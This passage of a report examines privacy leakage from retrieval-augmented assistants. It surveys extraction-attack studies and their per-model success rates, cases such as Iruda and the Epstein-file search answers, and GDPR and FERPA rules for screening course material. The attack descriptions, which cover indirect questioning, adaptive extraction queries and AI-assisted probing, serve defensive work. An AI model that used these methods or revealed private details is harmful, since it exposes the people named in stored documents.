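A user can retrieve private details about Maria with an ordinary question about her. Including her name helps the search, especially if the software matches keywords as well as embeddings, and asking about her makes the model more likely to repeat what the search finds. A classmate who asks out of concern for Maria might learn something that the lecturer told her in private.

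In the closest large experiment, *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent 48 people in four communities and write 31,972 documents for them, including chats, emails and purchase histories. Some documents contained secrets, each with a list of the people allowed to know it. Each person had an assistant that searched their documents and answered in their name. Another model then played someone who was not on the list and tried to learn a secret in up to ten turns, either by asking directly or by bringing up related subjects.

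Without special instructions, the five assistants disclosed the secret in 15.8 per cent of conversations on average. Under direct questioning, the rates ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5-Nano to 27 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The search fetched a document containing a secret in 62.8 per cent of turns, so the model usually left the secret out of its answer. An instruction to guard secrets lowered disclosures to 5.1 per cent, but the retrieval rate barely changed, at 62.3 per cent, because the instruction affects only the model, not the search.

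If every turn carried the same risk, these figures would mean that the model revealed a secret in about 3 per cent of the turns in which the search had fetched one. With this rough estimate of q = 0.03, the detail in the example assistant has a 26 per cent chance of disclosure over the term instead of 63 per cent. The estimate is probably low, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete revelations, not hints. On the other hand, their assistants imitated a chatty private person, and a course assistant that explains thermodynamics may have less reason to mention personal details.

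Indirect questioning worked in 15.3 per cent of conversations, almost as often as direct questioning (16.3 per cent). This shows that a system that blocks only blunt questions would miss a patient questioner. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also conclude that exposure is often incidental and that an innocent change of subject could cause it. Their experiment does not establish this, because the indirect questioner was still trying to learn the secret and kept steering the conversation towards it.

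### Ordinary questions

None of the experiments above measured how often a model repeats a private aside when a student simply wants help with the course, though for most operators this is the important number. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) illustrates the danger with a medical assistant that includes details of an identifiable patient when answering a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy, but it does not report how often this happens.

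Some results suggest that q is much lower for ordinary questions than under attack. When Zeng and colleagues left out the instruction to reproduce the text, the search fetched a wider range of documents but the models copied little. The answer about the golf tournament also left out every phone number. A model that only answers the question will usually omit unrelated details.

Other results are less reassuring. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, harmless-looking questions made GPT-5.1 reproduce more than half of a fetched chunk in 27 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the collection. Those questions were designed to draw out stored text, so real students' questions would probably do so less often. But a student who asks for a full explanation of fugacity also wants much of what the chunk contains, and a long answer that follows the transcript closely is more likely to include the sentence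 about Maria.

Models can also add private information that nobody asked for. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested Gemini's memory of its user, a store of personal facts from earlier conversations. When Gemini sent emails to other people, it included remembered facts that the current conversation had not supplied, at a rate of 31.9 per cent. Examples were a home address, an immigration status and details of a miscarriage. The experiment gives no rate for a course assistant, because writing an email for someone invites personal facts more than explaining an equation does, and the memory consists almost entirely of such facts.

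The gap in the evidence reflects what researchers choose to study. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that only 21 mainly measured disclosure or reconstruction of the stored content. Only 16 considered an authorized user, as students usually are. Until someone measures ordinary use directly, an operator should treat q = 0.1 as a placeholder and try a range of values.

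### From emails and medical records to course material

Medical and email collections contain private information much more densely than lecture transcripts do. In a collection of patients' dialogues, nearly every chunk is about somebody's health, so an attacker who copies 300 chunks gets health information about roughly 300 people, whereas 300 chunks from the example assistant would contain about six private details. Forum exports and support tickets are closer to the Enron emails, with names, signatures and phone numbers throughout, so an operator who stores them should expect results nearer to those in the experiments.

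How likely a model is to repeat a retrieved detail seems to carry over from one document collection to another better than how likely the search is to retrieve it. When Zhang and colleagues used the attack by Zeng and colleagues on GPT-5.1, between 85 and 100 per cent of queries succeeded in all four collections. The share of possible chunks that the search fetched varied much more, from 36 per cent in the medical and scientific texts to 87 per cent in the emails. An operator can therefore learn something from published tests about how likely a model is to copy retrieved text, but needs the assistant's own index and typical questions to estimate p, the likelihood of retrieval.

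The Enron emails have also been public for years, and Khaderi and colleagues note that they are part of The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Models may copy text more easily if they saw it in training. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2's copying score rose by about 9 points on average when they replaced new Wikipedia articles with the Harry Potter books, which the model had probably seen in training. A private lecture transcript is new to the model, so experiments with Enron may overstate the risk slightly. However, the copying scores on new Wikipedia articles were still high, so a text gets little protection from being new to the model.

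It is still unclear how easily an attacker could extract the remark about Maria, because it is a spoken aside. Emails introduce phone numbers with standard phrases, which attackers can use to steer a search towards them. A spoken aside has no such phrase, and its chunk is mostly about something else, so it is harder to find on purpose. An attacker could still copy it along with everything else about fugacity. Zhang and colleagues also note that they tested only English texts, so operators with collections in other languages have less evidence to rely on.

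### Whether newer models repeat less

Newer models do not consistently repeat less of the stored text. Zhang and colleagues reused the attack by Zeng and colleagues two years later, with a similar threshold for a successful copy, so the results can be roughly compared. In 2024, 48 per cent of the attack messages succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo on the Enron emails. The table gives the later results for the same attack, for RAG-Thief, which builds each query on earlier answers, and for IKEA, which asks harmless-looking questions.

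| Model | Attack by Zeng and colleagues | RAG-Thief | IKEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.5% | 61.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 4.0% | 27.0% |
| o4-mini | 31.7% | 46.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 14.0% | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5% | 98.5% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 97.3% | 3.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 resisted one attack in the table almost completely but had almost no defence against another. An operator who tried only the older attack would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and the opposite mistake is possible with GPT-5.1. No model in the table resisted all three attacks.

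Zhang and colleagues found that models which scored higher on a test of following instructions also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). A request to reproduce the fetched text is itself an instruction, so models that follow instructions better may carry it out more reliably. The researchers also found more leakage from assistants whose answers kept closer to the fetched text, which operators usually want. Instruction-following scores still leave about two-thirds of the variation in leakage between models unexplained, so a model can follow instructions well without leaking much.

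Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, also find large differences. *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports low leakage from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and high leakage from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Loose Lips* (2026), models leaked more as conversations grew longer, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, leaked more than their non-reasoning counterparts. Smaller models often leaked more than larger ones, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues found when models were told to copy text. A larger model may be better both at recognising that a fact is private and at obeying a user who demands it, so an operator cannot predict from size alone whether a particular assistant will leak more or less.

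## Recorded leaks and whom they harmed

Experiments can count how often an assistant repeats a stored detail, but three real cases give a better idea of how leaks affect people. In South Korea, a chatbot answered strangers with other people's private messages. In the United States, survivors of sexual abuse allege that AI search tools repeated their personal details from government files. In the third case, a medical chatbot had a harmless knowledge base but left its users' conversations open to anyone.

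### Iruda

Iruda was a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student and talked to people on Facebook Messenger. Its developer, the South Korean company Scatter Lab, also ran a dating advice app, whose users sent in excerpts of their conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the privacy regulator's investigation, reports that Scatter Lab trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users of two apps. The company also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected its replies.

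Iruda's collection was its response database. Iruda sent stored messages instead of writing new answers, so q, the chance of repeating a fetched detail, was 1.

The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. Some identifying details evidently remained in the response database too. Kim reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Iruda's answers included names, addresses and bank account numbers of the app's users.

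More than 750,000 people used Iruda within a month of its release. It became notorious in January 2021 after complaints about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and the press coverage prompted the Commission to investigate. The leak affected both the people who had submitted their conversations and the people they had been talking to. Kim points out that Scatter Lab never asked the second group for consent. If a man submitted his chats to get advice about his girlfriend, something she had told him in confidence could end up in the chatbot.

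In April 2021 the Commission found eight violations of the country's privacy law, some of them about consent. The apps' terms mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab maintained that users had agreed. The Commission decided that nobody could have guessed from those words that a chatbot would use their messages, so the company had gone beyond the purpose for which it collected them. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists further violations, including using information about people's sex lives without separate consent and failing to destroy the data of people who had left the service.

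The Commission also found that Scatter Lab had published messages containing information that could identify particular people. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company shared its AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. These contained 22 first names without surnames and 34 locations, and showed people's gender and whether they were friends or partners. South Korean law lets companies share pseudonymised data, in which codes or gaps replace the identifying details, but the data must not include anything that could identify a particular person.

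Fixing one of these failures would not have fixed the other. The chatbot could still have revealed bank account numbers even if every app user had given explicit consent. Removing every name and number would still have left Scatter Lab using intimate conversations for a purpose the people who wrote them had not accepted. Screening deals only with the identifiers, so an operator who has no right to use a set of documents needs to leave them out, however well a program cleans them.

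The Commission fined Scatter Lab 55.5 million won and imposed a penalty of 47.8 million won. The total of 103.3 million won (about 92,900 US dollars) was roughly 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. The Commission also ordered the company to correct its practices, and Scatter Lab said it would comply. The Commission's chairman said the case had divided even the experts.

A group of people also sued Scatter Lab for using their personal data without consent. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025, more than four years after the investigation began. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the judgment as effective but under appeal.

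### Jane Doe 1 v. United States

In November 2025 the US Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish its unclassified files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019. The law exempted victims' personal information. The department had published more than 3 million pages by the end of January 2026, but some still showed survivors' names and contact details.

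A survivor suing as Jane Doe 1, with the court's permission, filed a case against the government and Google on 26 March 2026. In June, four more survivors joined her, and the plaintiffs added xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, as a defendant. They want to represent about 100 people. Most of what follows is their account, which no court has yet tested.

The collection in this case is much of the public web. The original complaint, *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026) by the plaintiff's law firm, Erickson Kramer Osborne, describes how Google's AI Mode breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and writes one answer from the results. Unlike the operator of a course assistant, who picks the lecture transcripts, Google did not pick the Epstein files by hand. The Justice Department was responsible for any screening before publication.

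The department told reporters that 500 reviewers had searched the files for victims' details and redacted thousands of names, according to CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026). It also said that reviewers had so far found unredacted victim details on 0.1 per cent of the released pages, which is 3,500 pages if the release contained 3.5 million, as the complaint says. At the same rate, screening would leave a private detail in ten of the example assistant's chunks. If these were on average subjects (p = 0.001 and q = 0.1), users would still see about two disclosures a term.

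The department attributed the mistakes to human error, technical error and the limits of its review software. The complaint alleges more specific faults, several of which an operator could easily repeat:

- Reviewers drew black boxes over words that anyone could still copy out of the PDF. (FindLaw reported this too.)
- They left the original text in some files' metadata.
- They accepted redactions that other agencies or private litigants had made earlier, without checking them.
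- They hid different parts of a person's details in different documents, so that a reader could put them together.
- They did not check whole batches of foreign-language documents, or files that their software could not handle.

The last fault is the easiest to overlook in a report on screening, because a program flags nothing in a file it can't open. The file then looks clean unless the program also lists the files it skipped.

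Jane Doe 1 alleges that AI Mode, when asked whether her name appeared in the files, confirmed that it did and described emails she had sent. The answer displayed her full email address as a link, so anyone could write to her with one click. It cited the unredacted documents and Jmail, a searchable database.

By 5 February 2026 the department had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents. The plaintiffs say this did not stop the answers. Jane Doe 1 and her lawyers say they wrote to Google several times in February and March, giving the exact web addresses, and that similar answers still appeared weeks after her first request. The amended complaint of June makes a similar allegation against xAI. If the plaintiffs are right, deleting a document at its source does little once other sites and indexes hold copies.

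The original complaint adds that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar tests. If so, an assistant with web access does not have to repeat everything on the web. But the plaintiff's side ran these tests, and the three products may have searched different pages, so the tests are weak evidence about how the products compare.

According to the complaint, strangers phone and email the survivors, threaten them, and accuse them of having conspired with Epstein. Some have had to pay for new phone numbers, security measures and counselling, or have lost income. Survivors can also no longer choose whether or when to tell other people about the abuse. The complaint argues that Google made this worse by bringing the details to a far larger audience than the government's site could have reached (Bloomberg Government, *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release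 of Personal Data*, 2026).

In August 2026 all three defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports their argument that the disclosure was not willful. The claim against the government is based on the Privacy Act of 1974, which allows damages only for intentional or willful violations. The plaintiffs reply that the department knew its checks were unreliable and chose to publish quickly anyway. If they win, each survivor would receive at least 1,000 dollars, and those who prove larger losses would receive more. The claims against Google and xAI rest on California law and include negligence and invasion of privacy.

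The court has not yet decided whether the claims against the two companies can proceed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America* records that the plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint on 13 November 2026. Judge Virginia DeMarchi then denied as moot the companies' motion to dismiss, because it concerned the previous complaint, and left them free to file another. On 26 November, IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reported that the Privacy Act claim against the Justice Department could go ahead. The survivors can now try to prove that claim, but the judge has not ruled that the department broke the law. The hearing on whether the survivors may represent the whole group is due in September 2027.

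### A medical chatbot with a clean collection

In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) examined a public chatbot that answered patients' questions about a disease. Its makers had carefully chosen just eight documents for its collection, mainly patient education materials and scientific articles. An operator who followed all the advice on screening might end up with a similar collection.

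The researchers first had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, probe the chatbot for weaknesses. The chatbot generally deflected requests to reveal its instructions. They then opened an ordinary web browser's developer tools, which show what a page sends and receives, and found that the page was sending the instructions to every visitor's browser anyway. The page also revealed the addresses of other parts of the system, which answered requests without a password.

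One of these returned the 1,000 most recent conversations, each with the patient's question, the chatbot's reply and the time. The conversations spanned several months and were in several languages. According to its published description, the chatbot did not store chat histories. When a visitor typed in the search box, the page also fetched suggestions that included earlier users' queries.

The records had no direct identifiers such as names, and Madrid-García and Rujas did not try to work out who had written them. They do not report that anyone else had copied the conversations, so they describe a risk of harm. Patients may ask a chatbot about symptoms or doubts that they would not mention to a doctor or relative, and someone who already knows a patient's circumstances might recognise her from such a question. The chatbot went offline for repairs after the researchers reported the problem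 to the developers in April 2026.

As with the toy maker's exposed chats, screening the documents could not have protected these patients. But the same fault also exposed the document collection, and the researchers could list all eight documents and rebuild their full text from the chunks. This did little harm to anyone's privacy because the documents were meant for patients. The same fault in the example assistant would expose all 200 private details at once, despite the low values of p and q for ordinary questions. Screening therefore limits the damage from security faults as well as from answers that reveal private details.

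### Kinds of harm

The harm from a disclosure depends on what the user can do with the information, and often on whether the user knows the person it describes. The length of the disclosed text matters very little. A thief may gain more from one bank account number than from a whole chat about somebody's weekend, but the chat may hurt that person more if an ex-partner reads it.

| Harm | What the answer has to reveal | Who has to see it |
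|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact or threats | A phone number, email address or home address | Anyone hostile, including a stranger |
| Fraud | An account or identity number, usually with a name | One dishonest user |
| Exposure of something private | An illness, a relationship or a failed exam, with enough to identify the person | Someone who knows the person |
| Unfair treatment | The same facts | Someone who makes decisions about the person |
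| Loss of trust | Any private detail | The person concerned, or others who hear of it |

The Epstein survivors report almost every kind of harm in the table. Answers from Scatter Lab's chatbot Iruda included addresses and account numbers, which strangers could misuse, and remarks that only a friend or former partner would recognise. The regulator's published findings describe what the company did with the data but not what happened to particular people, so the extent of each kind of harm is unknown.

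Leaked health information can do more lasting damage than a leaked account or phone number. A bank can issue a new account number within days, and a person can change her phone number with some trouble, but she cannot change a diagnosis or make a colleague forget it. An operator with little time might search only for numbers, because programs find them easily, and so miss sentences about someone's health.

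Loss of trust also affects people whose details were never leaked. Madrid-García and Rujas warn that privacy failures can make patients less willing to tell clinicians what they need to know. Similarly, a student who hears that the assistant mentioned Maria's operation may not ask for an extension when she needs one herself.

### What is different about schools and universities

The users of a course assistant usually know the people named in its documents. A stranger can do little with "Maria has another week because of her operation", but a class of 43 may have only one Maria. Partial removal, such as deleting only surnames, therefore protects people much less than it seems to. The Korean regulator objected even to 22 first names without surnames on a code-sharing site, although the site's readers had probably never met the people named.

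Descriptions can also identify a classmate when they are put together. Suppose a class of 43 has four tutorial groups. "Someone in the Tuesday group" could be any of about 11 people, but if only one of them missed the third quiz, "someone in the Tuesday group who missed quiz three" identifies her. Each fact is harmless alone, and the assistant may fetch them from different chunks. The Epstein complaint alleges that the same problem arose from details the department had hidden in one document and left visible in another.

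Users of some other assistants also know people in the documents. A resident who asks a town's assistant about noise complaints may live next door to the person who complained. If a workplace assistant reads a shared folder, an employee who asks about parental leave may get a passage from a colleague's application. But a university has many such groups of users, one per course, and new students join them every year.

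Schools face a further problem because many of the people named in their documents are children. In the Iruda case, the Commission found that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, and the Future of Privacy Forum says the accusations involved over 200,000 children. The apps had not checked anyone's age. A school knows its pupils' ages, so it has less excuse. Its documents may mention a custody dispute, a learning difficulty or a punishment. The child has usually had no say in whether anyone wrote this down, and the parents may never see a chatbot answer that repeats it.

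*Analyzing Security and Privacy Challenges in Generative AI Usage Guidelines* (Ng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that US law gives special protection to children under 13, but that the systems schools use for course materials and grades treat them like other students. It also describes an imbalance of power between schools and technology companies. Schools often adopt a product despite privacy concerns because they lack the resources to investigate it, and students and teachers then have little control over the data.

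Ng and colleagues give the example of AllHere Education, the company behind "Ed", a chatbot for schools in Los Angeles. When the company collapsed, it was unclear what would happen to the sensitive student data it had collected. This is a different problem from an assistant revealing a detail in an answer, and Ng and colleagues do not say that anyone misused the data. Screening could still help in such a case by keeping private details from reaching the supplier in the first place.

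Teachers' power over grades makes some disclosures more serious. Suppose a teaching assistant who marks reports asks the course chatbot how the lecturer handled late work last term, and the answer mentions Maria's operation. He may mark her more gently or decide that she is making excuses, and he may believe that knowing about the operation has no effect on him. Neither Maria nor her classmates can check whether it affected his marking. Marking reports without names does not help if hers mentions the week she was in hospital.

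The same power can keep a student from complaining. If the lecturer runs the assistant, Maria would have to tell the lecturer, who also grades her, that the lecturer's recording had exposed her. Complaining is easier when students can contact someone outside the course, such as the university's data protection officer.

University rules do not yet help staff much with these situations. Ng and colleagues read 46 guidance documents on generative AI that they collected from 43 universities in 12 countries in the second half of 2024. Most of the universities recognised privacy risks, but their guidance was often vague and mixed up different terms for sensitive data. A lecturer told to keep "sensitive data" out of an AI tool may think of exam results and medical certificates, but not of a remark made 52 minutes into a lecture.

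### Why a leak may go unrecorded

Unusual circumstances brought each of the three cases to light. Iruda had hundreds of thousands of users and was already in the news for its offensive remarks. The Epstein survivors had lawyers, and judges were already supervising related cases. Two researchers who knew where to look happened to examine the medical chatbot. None of these circumstances applies to a course assistant with 43 users, or to an assistant for a small town or a single office.

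When a course chatbot repeats a private detail, usually only one student sees the answer. The person it concerns is not in the conversation and has no reason to suspect a leak. The student may assume the detail was public because the university's own chatbot mentioned it, or that the chatbot made it up. Even a student who recognises the mistake may prefer not to draw more attention to, for example, a classmate's illness.

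The operator may not notice a leak either, because somebody would have to read the stored answers, and some operators keep none, for good privacy reasons. Anonymous logins protect the students who ask questions, but after a leak they also prevent the operator from finding out who read the answer and asking them not to pass it on.

An operator who finds a leak can often delete the chunk the same afternoon and tell only the people affected, or nobody. Whether the law requires a report depends on the country and on how serious the leak is. Universities and companies also want to avoid bad publicity. Even published cases can be hard to trace. Madrid-García and Rujas withheld the name of the chatbot, its developer and the disease to prevent misuse and avoid damaging patients' trust in such tools. The precaution was reasonable, but a patient who used the chatbot cannot learn from their paper that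 her questions were open to anyone.

An operator who has received no complaints has learned very little about whether the assistant leaks. Suppose the example assistant discloses a private detail ten times in a term, each time to a different student, and each student has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The operator would receive no reports in about 60 per cent of terms (0.95¹⁰). Even with 40 disclosures, the figure expected if all 200 details were in average chunks, there would be no reports in about 13 per cent of terms. The 5 per cent is a guess, and a visible button for reporting private information might raise it.

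## Deciding what may stay in the collection

An operator reading the sources will find many details about people, most of them harmless. The operator needs a rule for removing details that would expose Maria without deleting every name, which would spoil the lecture notes. The rule must be clear enough that two colleagues applying it to the same sentence will usually agree.

### Whether the assistant needs the detail

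The Datenschutzkonferenz states in its October 2025 guidance that operators must remove or anonymise personal data they do not need. This requirement appears among practical advice on preparing documents, next to a reminder to remove headers and page numbers. The regulators add that operators choose which documents to store, so they need not add more personal data than the purpose requires.

To apply the test, a reviewer can cross out the detail and ask which question the assistant could no longer answer. The transcript still explains fugacity without the remark about Maria's operation, but a student who asks about the gas alarm gets no help if every emergency number is crossed out.

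The result depends on the assistant's purpose, so the operator should first write down a narrow one. "Helping students" would justify almost anything, even a list of who failed last year, because a student choosing a project partner might find it helpful, whereas "answering questions about the content, deadlines and rules of this course" would exclude that list. The Datenschutzkonferenz also tells operators to check whether indexing a document still serves its original purpose. A university that recorded lectures for absent students should check this before it loads the transcripts.

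Necessity alone doesn't justify keeping a detail, because a useful detail can still be wrong to reveal. For example, if a student asks whether the lecturer has ever granted an extension for an operation, Maria's case may be the only information in the collection that answers the question accurately.

### Whether the users ought to see it

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes privacy as the appropriate flow of information about people. Under this theory, called contextual integrity, a patient loses no privacy when she describes her symptoms to her doctor, but she loses privacy if the doctor tells her employer. The theory describes each flow by five parameters, and changing any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

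| Parameter | The lecturer talks to Maria after class | The assistant answers a student |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Sender | The lecturer | The assistant |
| Recipient | Maria | Any student who asks, this year or later |
| Type of information | Her operation and her extension | Her operation and her extension |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence | On request, to anyone with a login |

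The words are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed. Less changes when a student has made the remark in front of the whole class, at least while only that class uses the assistant.

In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider turn the theory into a procedure. The reviewer identifies the social setting, describes the flow of information, and compares it with the norms of that setting. If the flow fits the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaks a norm or no norm covers it, the reviewer weighs the effects on the people involved, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Operators will often find no norm, because people have not yet settled what a course assistant may repeat from an old forum thread.

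Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, arguing that they usually reflect a compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, since some practices are established only because they suit powerful people. Her point that privacy also serves the purposes of fields like medicine and teaching is easier to accept, because both suffer when people stop confiding in doctors or teachers for fear of a leak.

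Researchers often use only part of the theory. *Position* (2025), a critique of work on language models, describes one study that used three parameters and another that mentioned none. A house rule such as "names are allowed" is just as incomplete, because it does not specify whose names or who may see them. Nissenbaum accepts a shorter list of parameters when circumstances fix the others. In a course assistant, the sender is always the assistant and the operator knows who can log in, so the reviewer only has to record whom each item concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the person first shared it. If the university later opens the assistant to more people, someone has to go through the notes again.

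### Personal data and special categories in the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A named lecturer's office hours count, and so does Maria's operation. An operator may keep personal data if it has a legal basis, such as consent or a public task, and follows the GDPR's other rules, including data minimisation.

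These duties begin before anyone asks the assistant a question. BayLfD points out that data protection law covers collecting and preparing the documents, turning them into embeddings, adding passages to the prompt and producing the answer. An operator cannot justify keeping an unnecessary address in the index by showing that no answer has included it.

Stricter rules apply to data about health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, and to genetic data and biometric data that identifies someone. The GDPR forbids processing these special categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and has a separate article on criminal convictions. The Datenschutzkonferenz accepts that a RAG system may hold such data if the operator meets all the legal requirements, partly because the operator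 can control who can access each part of an index. This could help a hospital whose ward staff need patient records, but not a lecturer who left a diagnosis in a transcript, because the course assistant never needed the diagnosis.

The special categories also omit much that people want to keep private. A failed exam, a debt, a home address and a quarrel with a project partner are all ordinary personal data. An operator who removes only the special categories would leave such details in the collection.

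### Education records and directory information in FERPA

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and universities that receive money through Education Department programmes. It protects "education records", which the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations defines as records that directly relate to a student and are maintained by the institution or someone acting for it. The definition covers audio and video as well as paper, but excludes records about employees in their role as employees.

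The regulations also exempt notes that a teacher keeps as a private memory aid, as long as nobody else can see them except a temporary substitute. The speaker note about not calling on Tom might qualify while it stays on the lecturer's own computer, but loading the slides into an assistant would end the exemption.

Recording a class can create an education record. SUNY Suffolk, a community college in New York State, notes that teachers generally do not disclose education records while teaching, but that recordings may be education records if the college keeps them. According to UNC Charlotte's *Classroom Recordings & FERPA*, a recording of the instructor alone is not an education record, but any part in which an identifiable student asks a question is. UIC's *Lecture Recording Privacy FAQ* makes the same distinction.

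Maria's conversation probably counts too. The U.S. Department of Education's *When is a photo or video of a student an education record* distinguishes recordings that directly relate to a student from those in which the student only appears in the background. Its examples of the first kind include a classroom video of a student having a seizure and a recording of a staff meeting about a student's grades. Neither example depends on whether anyone meant to record the private part. But the Department judges each case separately, and none of its examples is a stray remark about an extension.

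UNC Charlotte lets instructors share a recording with students in the same course. To share it with students in a later term, instructors must either get voluntary written consent from each identifiable student or remove whatever identifies them. The example assistant has 6,900 chunks of transcripts from three terms. If the terms are equally long and one is the current term, about 4,600 chunks come from earlier classes. Someone would have to check all of these under the rule, although most will contain no student.

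Under FERPA, an institution may disclose "directory information" without individual consent if it has announced that it does so and the student has not opted out. UNC Charlotte tells instructors to check their class lists each term for students who have opted out. Directory information is information that people would not generally consider harmful to disclose. It can include a student's name, address, telephone number, date of birth, honours and awards, but not a social security number. A home address can be legal to disclose and still fail the necessity test, because answering questions about thermodynamics doesn't require it.

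Universities that use an outside company rely on another rule, the school-official exception, which lets them share education records with the company without asking each student. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* lists four conditions. The company must do work that the institution would otherwise give to employees, and the institution must directly control how the company uses and maintains the records. The company may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them. It must also meet the criteria that the institution's annual notice to students sets out for school officials with a legitimate educational interest.

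The exception covers giving the transcript to the company that runs the assistant. It doesn't permit the assistant to tell Maria's classmates about her operation, because they aren't school officials. A university that has checked only its contract with that company still hasn't addressed what the assistant may reveal to other students.

Students cannot easily enforce these rules themselves. *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the law gives them no right to sue a school for breaking it. The Education Department investigates and can ultimately withhold federal money. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports an agreement to move the office responsible to the Justice Department. Knott (2026), in *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*, reports that the Education Department withdrew 118 guidance documents on 3 December 2026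 and opened a searchable archive of them. Operators should check that archive before relying on the Department's guidance. Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulations themselves.

### Who answers for the collection

Legal responsibility rests mainly with the institution. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a university that offers an assistant for its courses will normally be one. In BayLfD's example, the public body that deploys an assistant is responsible for the documents connected to it. That body can correct or limit the documents and answer requests about them, but it may need the supplier's help with the models and should secure that help by contract. FERPA binds the whole institution, so a department that runs its own assistant must also comply.

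A supplier that only follows the university's instructions is a processor under the GDPR, with its own duties, such as keeping the data secure. If it helps decide what the data is for, it may share responsibility as a joint controller. The contract therefore matters. AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors*, a column from the association of American registrars and admissions officers, warns that many suppliers ask institutions to accept standard online terms instead of a negotiated contract, which creates significant compliance risks for student data. An institution will find it hard to prove that it directly controls a supplier if the supplier wrote the terms.

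The instructor is often the only person who knows what is in the files, but rarely has the authority to sign a contract or the time to study privacy law. University guidance may not help, since Ng and colleagues found it was often vague. A sensible division is for the institution to approve the tool and write the rule, and for the instructor to apply the rule to the documents and refer doubtful cases to a named person. If an instructor uploads transcripts to a personal account with an outside service, the institution loses control of them, perhaps without knowing it.

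### Applying the rule to hard examples

Suppose an old announcement reads "My office hours are Tuesday 2 to 4, but not this week, as I'm having chemotherapy." The lecturer published the hours because students need them, but nobody needs to know about the illness once the week is over. FERPA would probably not protect the health detail, because it concerns an employee, whereas the GDPR treats health data as a special category. Whichever law applies, the operator should remove the detail, because the lecturer mentioned it only to explain an absence to one class. The cancellation can go as well, because it is out of date.

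Even praise can name a student unnecessarily. "Priya asked an excellent question: why do fugacity and pressure coincide for an ideal gas?" is a good passage, and Priya may be proud of it, but later students need only the question. Changing "Priya asked" to "a student asked" preserves everything useful. However, if the lecturer adopts a method that Priya invented and teaches it under her name, she deserves credit like any other author, and the operator should ask her whether she wants it.

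A list of scholarship holders is harder, because the name of a scholarship can reveal why someone received it. FERPA's directory information includes "honors, and awards", without separating awards for merit from awards for need. Yet naming the recipients of a grant for poor or disabled students reveals something about their finances or health. It is hard to argue that people would generally consider this harmless. An assistant for applicants needs the conditions, amount and deadline, so the operator can leave out the recipients. If the assistant answers questions about the university's history, the winners of a publicly announced prize for the best thesis can stay, provided they have not opted out.

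Case studies can identify people without naming them. For example, a teacher-training course might discuss a boy with a stammer at a village school where his father is the caretaker. Anyone from the village would recognise him. FERPA's test is whether a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, could identify the student with reasonable certainty. This is stricter than asking whether a stranger could identify him, but it leaves out people who do have personal knowledge, such as classmates who were there. An operator whose users may include such people should apply a stricter test than the law does. In this example, the operator can delete the father's job and the village, because the lesson is about the stammer. If the lesson depends on the unusual circumstances, the operator needs the family's consent or an invented case.

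An author's name on a cited paper is the easiest of these to decide. The operator should keep it, because she put it there so that readers would know who wrote the paper, and students need it to find and cite her work. The paper's first page may also give her private email address, and the acknowledgements may thank a relative for support during an illness. The assistant needs neither detail. The operator should remove a student's name from a sample report, even though it may be stored in the same "author" field as the name on a published paper.

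### Details that are already public

Operators will hear the objection that removing a public detail from the assistant protects nobody, and this is often true. If searching for a person's name online immediately brings up the same fact, the assistant adds little. Some facts also ought to be easy to find. Nissenbaum gives the example of representatives' votes, which voters expect to know.

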